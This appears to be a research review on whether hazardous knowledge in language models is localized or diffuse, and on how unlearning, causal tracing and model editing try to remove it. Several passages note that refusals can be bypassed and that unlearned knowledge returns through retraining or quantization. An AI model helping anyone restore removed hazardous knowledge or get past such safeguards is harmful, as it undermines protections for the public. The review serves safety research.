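# Which dangerous knowledge domains are localized in language models and which are diffuse

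## What it means for knowledge to be localized or diffuse

By learning to predict text, large language models acquire much of the knowledge in it, including technical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Whether that knowledge can be removed depends on how a model stores it. Knowledge is localized if a small, identifiable set of model parts carries it and removing those parts leaves other abilities nearly intact. It is diffuse if it is spread over many parts that also serve other abilities. The birthplace of a minor politician is plausibly localized, while a virologist's working knowledge seems more likely to be diffuse because it draws on cell biology, statistics and laboratory routine. Whether hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear physics is localized or diffuse is an empirical question, and the answer may differ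 among the four fields.

Whether dangerous knowledge is localized or diffuse affects how well it can be removed from a model. Developers mainly rely on training models to refuse dangerous requests. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removing the knowledge instead, because attackers can get past a refusal but can't extract knowledge the model lacks. Developers can leave the material out of the training data, which is called data filtering, or change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned the material, which is called unlearning. If dangerous knowledge is localized, unlearning could remove it with little effect on the model's other abilities. If it is diffuse, unlearning also removes other knowledge, so a model that has lost hazardous virology will be less useful to a vaccine laboratory.

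### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each block in a stack adds to in turn. Each block contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, such as from a name early in a sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word. Each block also contains an MLP layer, which processes every position separately. Researchers have traced much factual recall to these MLP layers. After the last block, the model turns the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

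A transformer's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights for a particular input. Knowledge is stored in the weights and becomes observable in the activations, but a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt used a small transformer with 254 million weights in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026). The model has 16 blocks, a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, 32 attention heads per block and 4,096 hidden units in each MLP layer. Each MLP layer has about 8.4 million weights (1,024 × 4,096 going in, and as many coming out). Beam, an open model described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501 billion weights, roughly two thousand times as many as the small transformer.

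Ordinary training has no step that assigns a text to particular weights. After the model predicts a batch of text, the training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight involved would have reduced the error, then adjusts all of those weights at once. A paragraph on polio shifts millions of weights slightly, and a paragraph on bread shifts many of the same ones. When two subjects require similar internal steps, weights that serve both lower the error on both, so training favors sharing. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that facts have no isolated units of their own and overlap with other learned material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds that unlearning methods therefore act on parameters that general capability also uses. Sharing is only a tendency, so a rare fact could still end up mostly in a few weights, and this argument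 does not measure how localized any particular domain is.

### Four meanings of "localized"

Researchers use "localized" for at least four different properties. It can mean that few weights hold the knowledge. It can mean that the topic appears in the activations as one or a few features, which are patterns of internal activity, usually directions in activation space, that each represent one recognizable concept. It can mean that correct answers depend on a few parts of the model and fail when someone disables them. Or it can mean that someone could delete the knowledge and lose little else. A developer who wants a safer model cares about this last property, but evidence for one of the other three doesn't by itself establish it.

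Knowledge can be scattered across a model's weights and hard to remove even when it is visible in one direction and, in one format, depends on one component. In an invented example, a model can answer questions about cheese. One direction in its residual stream is active whenever the text concerns cheese, and a simple classifier that uses only that direction separates cheese text from other text almost perfectly. But the fact that rennet curdles milk is stored in weights shared with protein chemistry, and the fact that Roquefort comes from southern France is stored in weights shared with French geography. If the cheese direction is erased, the model may still complete a sentence about rennet correctly. In quiz questions, a single late attention head carries the answer to the final position. Disabling that head reduces the quiz score to chance, but the head held no facts about cheese, and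 the model still uses them through another route when asked for a recipe.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) puts the causal meaning formally. Give every component *c* of the model a score *S(c)*, choose a threshold τ, and the localization is the set

C_τ = { c : |S(c)| > τ }.

A high enough threshold makes almost any knowledge look compact, and different scores find different parts. Output tracing scores components by their causal effect on the model's answer. The paper's alternative looks for where the model retrieves the fact. For questions about athletes, it selects the layers where a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) rapidly gets better at naming the athlete's sport. As in the cheese quiz, output tracing may pick out the parts that deliver an answer in the tested format, and an edit to them may fail when the question is asked in another form.

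Methods for locating knowledge are hard to check in ordinary models because the true location is unknown. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using one attribution method to grade another is circular, since both could agree and be wrong. They therefore created models with known locations by further training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on profiles of invented people. Each of six groups of profiles could update only its own 5% of the eligible weights. Leading unlearning methods suppressed the right outputs but poorly targeted the weights that held the profiles, and the information could resurface. A simple method applied to the correct weights erased the profiles well and resisted attempts to restore them.

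That seems to conflict with an earlier result. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined unlearning that updates only selected regions of a model. According to Boglioni and colleagues' summary, success did not causally depend on updating the parameters that localization methods had selected. Both results can hold if those methods selected the wrong parameters, or if ordinary training leaves no uniquely right ones to select. The location of the LACUNA profiles was known because the experimenters chose it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes the cautious position that evidence about location is one input to the decision about which weights to update, but is not enough to settle it.

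### Why small is not the same as separable

Correctly locating knowledge in a small part of a model gives little indication of how much its removal will damage other knowledge. Suppose hazardous chemistry occupied 1% of a 254-million-weight model, about 2.5 million weights. If nine tenths of those weights also served ordinary chemistry, zeroing them could seriously damage the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry. Removing a body of knowledge ten times larger could leave everything else intact if its weights served no other purpose. The damage depends on overlap, and the usual term for this effect is entanglement, the degree to which removing one body of knowledge damages another because the two share facts, skills or model parts.

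Wybitul and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far. They trained six models on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the tokens. In five of the six, they steered biology's updates into a small set of weights for part or all of the training, which also moved the models' internal representations of biology away from those of other subjects. They then applied the same three unlearning methods, with the same data, to all six models and compared them at an equal rise in biology loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts biology text. Under two methods, the most disentangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage to other subjects as the ordinary model did. Under the third, the advantage was only a factor of about 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. All six models were trained on the same amount of biology text, so that amount cannot explain the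 difference. The researchers concede that the training procedure may have changed other properties besides entanglement. Wikipedia biology in a small model is also very different from weapons knowledge in a large one.

### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a domain is localized, and they do not always agree.

One way to test whether knowledge is localized is to probe a model's activations, trace causal effects or disable parts of the model, and see how few parts account for its performance. Depending on the method, the result is evidence of where the knowledge is stored, where it can be detected, or which parts the performance causally depends on. The cheese example shows why it matters to distinguish among these.

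Another test measures how much removing the knowledge damages the model's other abilities. The experimenter picks a forget set, the data whose influence is to be removed, and a retain set, the data on which performance must be preserved, then measures how much the model's loss rises on each. A large rise on the retain set for a given rise on the forget set indicates that the knowledge is entangled. The choice of retain set can make a method look better than it is. Li and colleagues collected subject-specific retain sets for biology and cybersecurity but got better results with general Wikipedia text, because closely related material risked teaching back what they were removing. Their method then kept general biology and computer science nearly intact, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, which an average over all subjects would mostly hide.

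*RippleBench* (2025) measures how far the damage from unlearning spreads to related topics. It starts from the topics of 1,273 hazard-related biology questions, retrieves 1,000 neighboring Wikipedia topics for each, and uses them to generate 352,961 questions at distances from 0 to 998. A sharp drop in accuracy at distance zero, with little beyond it, would suggest that the hazardous knowledge is separable, while a drop that shrinks gradually with distance would suggest entanglement. The correct answer is B or C in about 82% of the generated questions, so absolute scores are unreliable, but the change in a model's score after unlearning is still informative.

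The relearning test measures how fast removed knowledge returns when the altered model is trained on a limited amount of the removed material. Quick recovery suggests that the method had suppressed the knowledge and left it in the weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary training on unrelated data sometimes restored the knowledge. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, likewise warn against judging removal by behavior alone and call for checks on the parameters. But a model may also recover quickly because it has enough related knowledge to learn the missing part again, as a trained chemist would. Experimenters can distinguish the two explanations by giving the same training to a model that never had the material and checking whether it learns as fast.

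That control model also provides the last test, which measures how much of the knowledge a model has without seeing the text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, a model trained on filtered data answers 60%, and guessing yields 25%. Then 35 of the full model's 55 points above chance, or 64%, did not require the filtered text. Deleting specialist documents will not remove what a model can infer from ordinary science. This share varies even among personal details. Someone's email address is often guessable from a name, while a driver's license number is close to arbitrary, and Boglioni and colleagues included both for this reason. A filtered model can also help decide when to stop unlearning. Wybitul and colleagues stopped each run soon after the loss on biology passed that of a model trained without biology, reasoning that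 any further rise reflects damage to the model rather than further forgetting.

### Facts and skills

A domain such as virology or computer security consists partly of facts, such as a name, a number or the property of a compound, and partly of skills, such as working out why an experiment failed or finding a bug in a program. A model can lack a single fact and still contain everything related to it. A skill draws on many facts and on general reasoning, and is also used in harmless work, so one would expect skills to be more diffuse than facts and to appear even in models trained without hazardous documents.

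Models with similar scores on multiple-choice questions can perform differently on practical tasks. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open models on both. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same on hazard-related biology questions (86.4% and 86.3%), but they scored 15.9% and 25.0% when asked to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail. In cybersecurity, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest multiple-choice score of the four (70.5%) but solved the fewest of 40 hacking exercises (7), while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest multiple-choice score (61.4%) and solved the most (11). The percentages for the two kinds of test can't be compared directly, because guessing can earn points on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended tasks. That difference is less likely to explain why the two models' order reversed in cybersecurity, although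 they were only four exercises apart.

Newer models have much stronger practical skills. xAI's Grok 4.6 reproduced 79.7% of the known software vulnerabilities in one benchmark, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Still, factual knowledge and practical skills did not improve together between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 90.9% to 90.0%, while accuracy on everyday laboratory skills rose from 71.1% to 80.7%.

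### The WMDP benchmark

Most of the evidence on hazardous domains comes from one public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which used the test, lists 3,668 four-option questions in the released version, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. An early version of the paper by Li and colleagues listed 4,157. The test has no nuclear section.

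Publishing truly dangerous questions would spread dangerous information, so Li and colleagues used a proxy. They had specialists write questions on precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous knowledge, and removed items that experts flagged as sensitive. They checked the proxy only in biology, by testing two models on 122 of the more dangerous questions, which they had kept private. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public biology set, before and after unlearning.

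WMDP's design also partly entangles hazardous knowledge with ordinary science, because its questions test knowledge close to both. In the early version, 130 of 412 chemistry questions fell under "general knowledge", and nearly half of the cybersecurity questions required the model to interpret assembly code, program functions or network packets, which depends more on skill than on knowing facts. A finding that the knowledge WMDP tests is diffuse may therefore overstate how diffuse the most dangerous details are.

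Scores have risen a long way since 2024.

| Model | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | Chemistry (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | – | Li and colleagues |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | – | Li and colleagues |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 63.6 | 64.6 | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 61.4 | 73.3 | Meta |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 | Meta |
| Beam | – | – | 62.4 | Reflection AI |
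| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 78.2 | Reflection AI |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 85.3 | xAI |

Rows from different testers are only roughly comparable. Reflection AI let the models write nothing. It compared the probabilities that each model gave to the labels A, B, C and D after the question, and counted the most probable label as the answer:

ŷ = argmax log p(ℓ | x), for ℓ in {A, B, C, D},

where *x* is the question with its options. Meta allowed long outputs, and xAI ran its model at high reasoning effort. The difference bears on localization, because a model that reasons before it answers may work out something that it does not store.

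A multiple-choice test is better evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge than that the model is dangerous. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The best models also score near 90%, which leaves little room for differences between them to show. A score that falls to 25% after unlearning may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model can no longer produce it in this format. After Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method, probes on the activations did barely better than chance, but the method did not prevent someone with the weights from retraining the model to relearn the knowledge.

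## Single facts about named people and places

The best candidate for localized knowledge is an isolated fact with a short answer, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. A model needs little reasoning to answer, and an experimenter can check the answer from a single word. If even a fact like this is spread across a model, virology is unlikely to be localized, because it involves thousands of connected facts and skills.

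### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a method they called causal tracing to look for the internal states that carry such a fact. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

In the first run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves its internal state at every token and every layer. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, it drops from 92.3% to 0.1%. The third run keeps the noise but restores one saved state, at one token and one layer, and lets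 the rest of the computation continue. The recovery measures how much that state contributes:

indirect effect = P(answer | noise, one state restored) − P(answer | noise).

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the model carries the fact.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. States just before the answer also mattered, which is unsurprising because the model has nearly finished computing the answer by then. The effect at the subject was a new finding, and it suggested that the model retrieves facts about the Space Needle while it processes "Needle", before it reaches the words that show the answer should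 be a city. Restoring the output of MLP layers at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Causal tracing acts on activations, so it shows where information about the answer is present, but only indirectly which weights supplied it. Experimenters usually restore several neighboring MLP layers together (five in most of the tests by Hase and colleagues), so a peak in the results identifies a band of layers rather than a single layer.

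### The rank-one edit

To test the weights themselves, Meng and colleagues tried to overwrite a fact by changing only the second weight matrix, *W*, in one MLP layer. They treated *W* as a lookup table. The layer turns the subject into a key vector, *k*, and multiplies it by *W* to get a value vector, which adds facts about the subject to the residual stream.

Suppose the new answer is to be "Paris". The method first computes the key by averaging the layer's activity for "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts. It then searches for a value *v* that leads the model to answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing the model's idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Finally, it replaces *W* with

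Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The difference *v* − *Wk* is the desired value minus the value the old matrix returns. The row vector (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ controls which inputs receive the correction. *C* describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that many subjects share. The denominator scales the correction so that the new matrix returns exactly *v* for the key *k*. For a different subject with key *k*′, the output shifts by Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*′, which is close to zero unless the two keys are similar. Any unintended damage should therefore mainly affect similar subjects.

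The edit is "rank-one" because, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains, the change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, the size in Wybitul and colleagues' small transformer, 5,120 numbers would be enough to specify a change to nearly all of the matrix's 4.2 million weights.

To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that each pair a true statement with a false alternative. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning a single layer inserted the false answers just as reliably but cut the figure for similar subjects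 to 40.4%. The edits worked in only one direction, so what a person would regard as one fact is at least two associations in the model. For example, editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

### Editing success as evidence of storage

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase and colleagues tested this inference on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They traced each fact, edited it at nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer.

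Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the standard place to edit GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The usual methods edit layers 4 to 9. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside those layers, but edits within them still worked.

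One reason is that edits worked almost everywhere. The average score was above 96% of the maximum at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing results to predict. This is also the main problem with using edits to confirm a location. If an editor can insert "Paris" at almost any layer, a successful insertion doesn't show where "Seattle" was stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others.

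They also tried edits that erased or strengthened the true answer, in case location mattered more for those. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

These results refute the assumption that developers should edit where causal tracing gives the strongest effect, but they don't refute the tracing results themselves. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows where a model's activations carry a fact, but argue that where best to intervene is a different question. Their experiments also leave open whether a better way of locating facts would help to remove them permanently. The researchers scored erasure by the probability of the answer, so an edit that blocked the answer but left the fact in the weights would have counted as a success.

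### How many parts one fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how much of a model takes part in recalling one fact, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts in each of two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For a question about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they replaced the model's internal state for Merkel with its state for Bill Gates at as many layers as they could, stopping when a replacement at any remaining layer would lose the answer "German".

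These sets contained 5.9 steps on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen3, counting the initial embedding as a step, and many skipped layers. The answer was usually available early, on average by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3. For about four fifths of the facts, the researchers found a second, longer set of layers deeper in the model that also produced the right answer.

This may explain the results of Hase and colleagues, because an edit could succeed at any stage that recall has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored. Some necessary layers may not store any of the fact and may only convert the subject into a form that later layers can use. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use the backup routes in normal operation, but the routes are still a problem for removal because disabling the main one may leave another open.

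Other evidence makes facts look much more compact. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other entity. They found a candidate neuron in Qwen2.5-7B for each of 200 well-known entities, and 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. For 131 of the entities, reversing the sign of the neuron's activity disrupted recall about that entity without destabilizing the model. Doing this to the neuron for Barack Obama lowered a score for recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

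They also tested whether activating one neuron was enough for the model to recall the facts. They took 109 questions that the model could answer, replaced the name in each with the letter X, and activated the missing entity's neuron. A correct answer appeared among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

However, a neuron for Obama gives access to all the facts the model stores about him, so disabling it can't remove his birthplace without also removing his profession. Some entities also share a neuron, as Japan does with the Empire of Japan and Madrid does with the football club Atlético de Madrid. The causal evidence was also weaker in the other six models. Yona and colleagues interpret the neurons as access points to facts stored in a more distributed form.

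A neuron can also strongly affect an answer without storing any of it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) re-examined "knowledge neurons", which Dai and colleagues identified in 2022 by calculating each neuron's influence on the answer. Across 20 prompts on different subjects, many of the same neurons kept appearing, and setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Neurons that store the facts should differ between prompts, and removing them should lower that probability. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) also reports many facts that do not fit the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of neurons, and proposes that the neurons involved depend on the query.

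### Using location to remove facts

The strongest evidence that location can help with removal comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Its main dataset links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football, and its experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The paper compared two ways of choosing the same number of weights to train. Output tracing tended to select later parts of the model that turn a recalled sport into an answer. The other method selected only the fact-lookup layers, the early MLP layers that retrieve the sport (from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8).

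One task was to remove every basketball player's sport from the model while keeping all other facts. The table gives the model's accuracy afterward. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original prompt (%) | Basketball players, multiple choice (%) | Other athletes (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
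| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

After training on the weights selected by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but still picked it for 76.7% of the players in multiple choice. Training the fact-lookup layers cut that to 11.0%. Guessing among the four sports would score 25%, so the model had probably learned to avoid "basketball" for these players, which is different from having no information about them. Training the whole model gave 19.6%, so in this task training the fact-lookup layers was better by only 8.6 percentage points, while training the weights selected by attribution patching was worse by 57.1.

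Editing the fact-lookup layers had a clearer advantage when the task was to make the model name a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, the model then chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than after any other kind of localized edit. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings, since causal tracing performed poorly in both studies.

These methods still change the same layers for every fact in the forget set. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TULIP* that the right layer depends on the input. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, and another copy on the same data with 5% removed. When they asked the second copy about the missing authors and replaced its internal state at one layer with the first copy's, it predicted every token of the missing answers. A transplant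 near the last layer would work almost trivially, because little computation remains. The more informative finding is that the earliest layer at which a transplant worked varied widely between inputs.

TULIP estimates this layer separately for each token of an answer. It converts the state at each layer directly into a prediction, and picks the earliest layer from which the correct token remains the top prediction. It then trains the model to reduce

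loss = cos²(h, w),

where *h* is the state at that layer and *w* is the vector that represents the token at the model's output. The loss is zero when the two are perpendicular, so that the state no longer points toward the answer. A second term keeps the model's states on other data close to their original values.

Kim and colleagues scored forgetting with the p-value of a test that compares the altered model with one that never saw the authors, so a higher score means the two are harder to tell apart. TULIP averaged 0.89 on the 5% split, and the next best method averaged 0.54. Four older methods also got higher forgetting scores when applied at the layers TULIP chose. But TULIP's score fell to 0.30 when the researchers reduced the weights to 4-bit precision, so the removal may have been fragile.

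TULIP reduced general knowledge more when the target was a whole field. On WMDP, it lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.7% to 37.0%, but general knowledge also fell, from 58.9% to 52.8%. In cybersecurity, however, the score fell from 42.7% to 26.7%, close to chance, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

### Facts learned together

How easily a fact can be removed on its own also depends on the training text it came from. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned three models with 2 to 7 billion weights on facts about invented people. In one version of the training data, each text stated a single fact, such as the name of someone's father. In another, a paragraph combined the same fact with a birthplace, a job and the names of relatives. The researchers then tried to remove one or a few of each paragraph's facts from the models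 and keep the rest.

On the scale used to measure the trade-off between forgetting and retention, 0.5 meant that the target facts and the other facts disappeared at about the same rate. When the model had learned each fact from its own text, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When it had learned them from mixed paragraphs, nearly all scores were close to 0.5, so unlearning could not remove the target facts without also removing others. Unlearning worked better when it removed everything in a paragraph together, or when it removed individual facts that each had their own sentence.

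Facts the model had learned from three paraphrases were harder to remove than facts learned from one text, but paraphrasing the whole training set improved the trade-off. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to organize its knowledge in a more structured way. They tested only facts learned in fine-tuning, so the effect may differ for facts from the original training. Still, encyclopedias and textbooks rarely give each fact its own document, and much of what a model learns about science comes from text like the mixed paragraphs.

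### What follows from a fact

A model may also be able to work out a removed fact from other facts. If it no longer links the Space Needle to Seattle, it may still store the facts that the tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair and that Seattle hosted the fair.

Editing experiments show that models connect a fact only loosely to its consequences. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether changing one fact in a model also changes others that depend on it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the test with the musician Prince. After an edit gives him a new sibling, the model should state that sibling's profession correctly. It should also name the new sibling when a question refers to Prince only as the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answer about who his mother is should stay the same.

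*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 such edits with each of three editing methods. Facts that followed logically from the edit changed correctly in 19% to 26% of cases. For questions about the new answer, such as the sibling's profession, the figure was 26% to 50%. Questions that identified the subject by description, as in the Paisley Park example, scored zero with all three methods, although two of the methods scored 100% when the question used another name for the subject. The uniform zero may be partly due to the test itself. Some of the expected changes are also debatable. For example, *ChainEdit* (2025) uses the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, which isn't true in many families. Even so, the low scores suggest that a model doesn't draw all related answers from a single record, so removing the direct answer can leave the related facts in place.

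Edits also change facts they should leave alone. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes damage to other facts about the same entity from damage to seemingly unrelated facts that have similar internal representations. In the SUIT results, models edited with the two better methods correctly answered only 50% to 60% of questions about facts independent of the edited one, such as who Prince's mother was.

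### How compact a single fact is

By the four tests, a single fact is fairly separable from unrelated knowledge, but the set of weights that stores it is not small. To edit 16 CounterFact facts, *Mechanistic Unlearning* targeted fact-lookup layers containing 1.13 billion weights, more than a tenth of any of the three models it used. Most of those weights surely have nothing to do with the 16 facts, and a later step that selected individual weights narrowed the change to about 6 million. That is still a broad region rather than a precise location, and nobody has shown that those weights are used only for the chosen facts.

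Removing a fact does little damage to distant knowledge, as the nearly unchanged scores for other athletes show. It does more damage to other facts about the same person, knowledge of similar subjects, and whatever else the model learned from the same passage. A forget set with clear boundaries, such as everything about one invented author, is therefore easier to remove than one detail of a famous person's life.

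How much a model relearns depends on the removal method and the facts. In the athlete experiments, the researchers retrained the altered models on half of the removed facts and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport reveals almost nothing about another's, so any recovery on the second half suggests that the information was still in the weights. As much as 63% came back when the researchers had used causal tracing to choose which weights to edit, and about 20% when they had edited the fact-lookup layers, though removing the facts by training the whole model gave competitive results. On CounterFact, no more than 7% came back with any method, so the test was too weak to distinguish them.

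A model has little chance of producing an arbitrary fact that was missing from its training data. Kim and colleagues' model, trained without the missing authors, still predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about them, but many of those tokens were probably ordinary grammar or words from the question. The model had learned the form of these answers but could not infer the name of a geology author born in Karachi, so it answered "Anaya Jehangir" instead of "Hina Ameen".

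## A fictional world: the Harry Potter books

If a self-contained body of knowledge is easier to remove than a single detail, a fictional world should be relatively easy to remove. The usual test is the world of the Harry Potter novels. Many of its names, such as Hogwarts and Quidditch, rarely occur elsewhere. Little other knowledge depends on this world, so a model that has forgotten the rules of Quidditch can still explain football. The text comes from seven known books, so the forget set has a clear boundary.

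In practice the boundary is less clear, because reviews, fan sites and news articles repeat much of what the books contain. Some models also memorize much more of popular books than of other books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. The continuations that Llama 3.1 70B would produce with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the first Harry Potter novel and 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a Richard Kadrey novel that was in the same training data.

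The names also turn up in other stories. *Speak, Memory* (2023) found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 filled in a character's missing name incorrectly, they were more likely to give a name from a book they had memorized than from one they had not, with odds of 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.37 for GPT-4.

### Replacing the names

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model forget the books. The obvious method, which reverses ordinary training and penalizes the model whenever it correctly predicts the books' next word, would also damage its English. Predicting most words in a novel depends on knowing the language, so penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mainly teach the model to forget what "my name is" means.

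Eldan and Russinovich instead wanted to train the model to make what they called the generic prediction, the word a model not trained on the books would predict. They had no such model, so they approximated its predictions in two ways.

First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" model continued "The scar on his" with "forehead" even when nothing else in the prompt concerned Harry Potter. Any word whose score had risen was probably specific to the books, so they lowered its score:

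v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline).

Each *v* is the list of scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and α was 5. In an invented example, the original model gives "Harry" a score of 10 and "John" a score of 8 as the next word after "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was". The reinforced model gives them 12 and 7. The generic score for "Harry" is then 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, while "John" stays at 8 and becomes the prediction.

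The formula fails when the original model is already almost certain of the answer, because further training then barely raises the score. For these cases, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list distinctive expressions from the books and suggest ordinary replacements. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries, which turned Hogwarts into "Mystic Academy", Quidditch into "Skyball" and Harry into "Jon". They then ran the original model on the translated text. Its predictions, after the correction from the reinforced model, became the training targets for the untranslated text. The model therefore learned to continue a sentence about Harry Potter as it would one about an unknown boy called Jon.

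This final training took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training. Eldan and Russinovich measured the result with 300 prompts and a "familiarity" score, which counted completions that revealed knowledge of the books and fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The altered model described Harry Potter's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". General abilities declined slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

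They also found that the model still revealed some knowledge of the books. It included Hogwarts in a list of famous fictional schools and gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. They published the model so that others could look for more examples.

### What later tests found

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter with only ten simple prompts. One answer correctly explained "muggle" as the series' word for a non-magical person but attributed the series to Terry Pratchett.

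Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more thoroughly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its familiarity score stayed below the original model's under every prompting method they tried, but that score depends mainly on distinctive Harry Potter terms, which the model had learned to avoid. It answered two-option trivia questions nearly as well as the original model, and short-answer questions better. For easy questions, probes recovered the right answer as accurately as they did from the original model. Further training on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought its familiarity score close to the original model's.

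Lynch and colleagues also found that the unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects, English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films, though much of its knowledge of the books remained.

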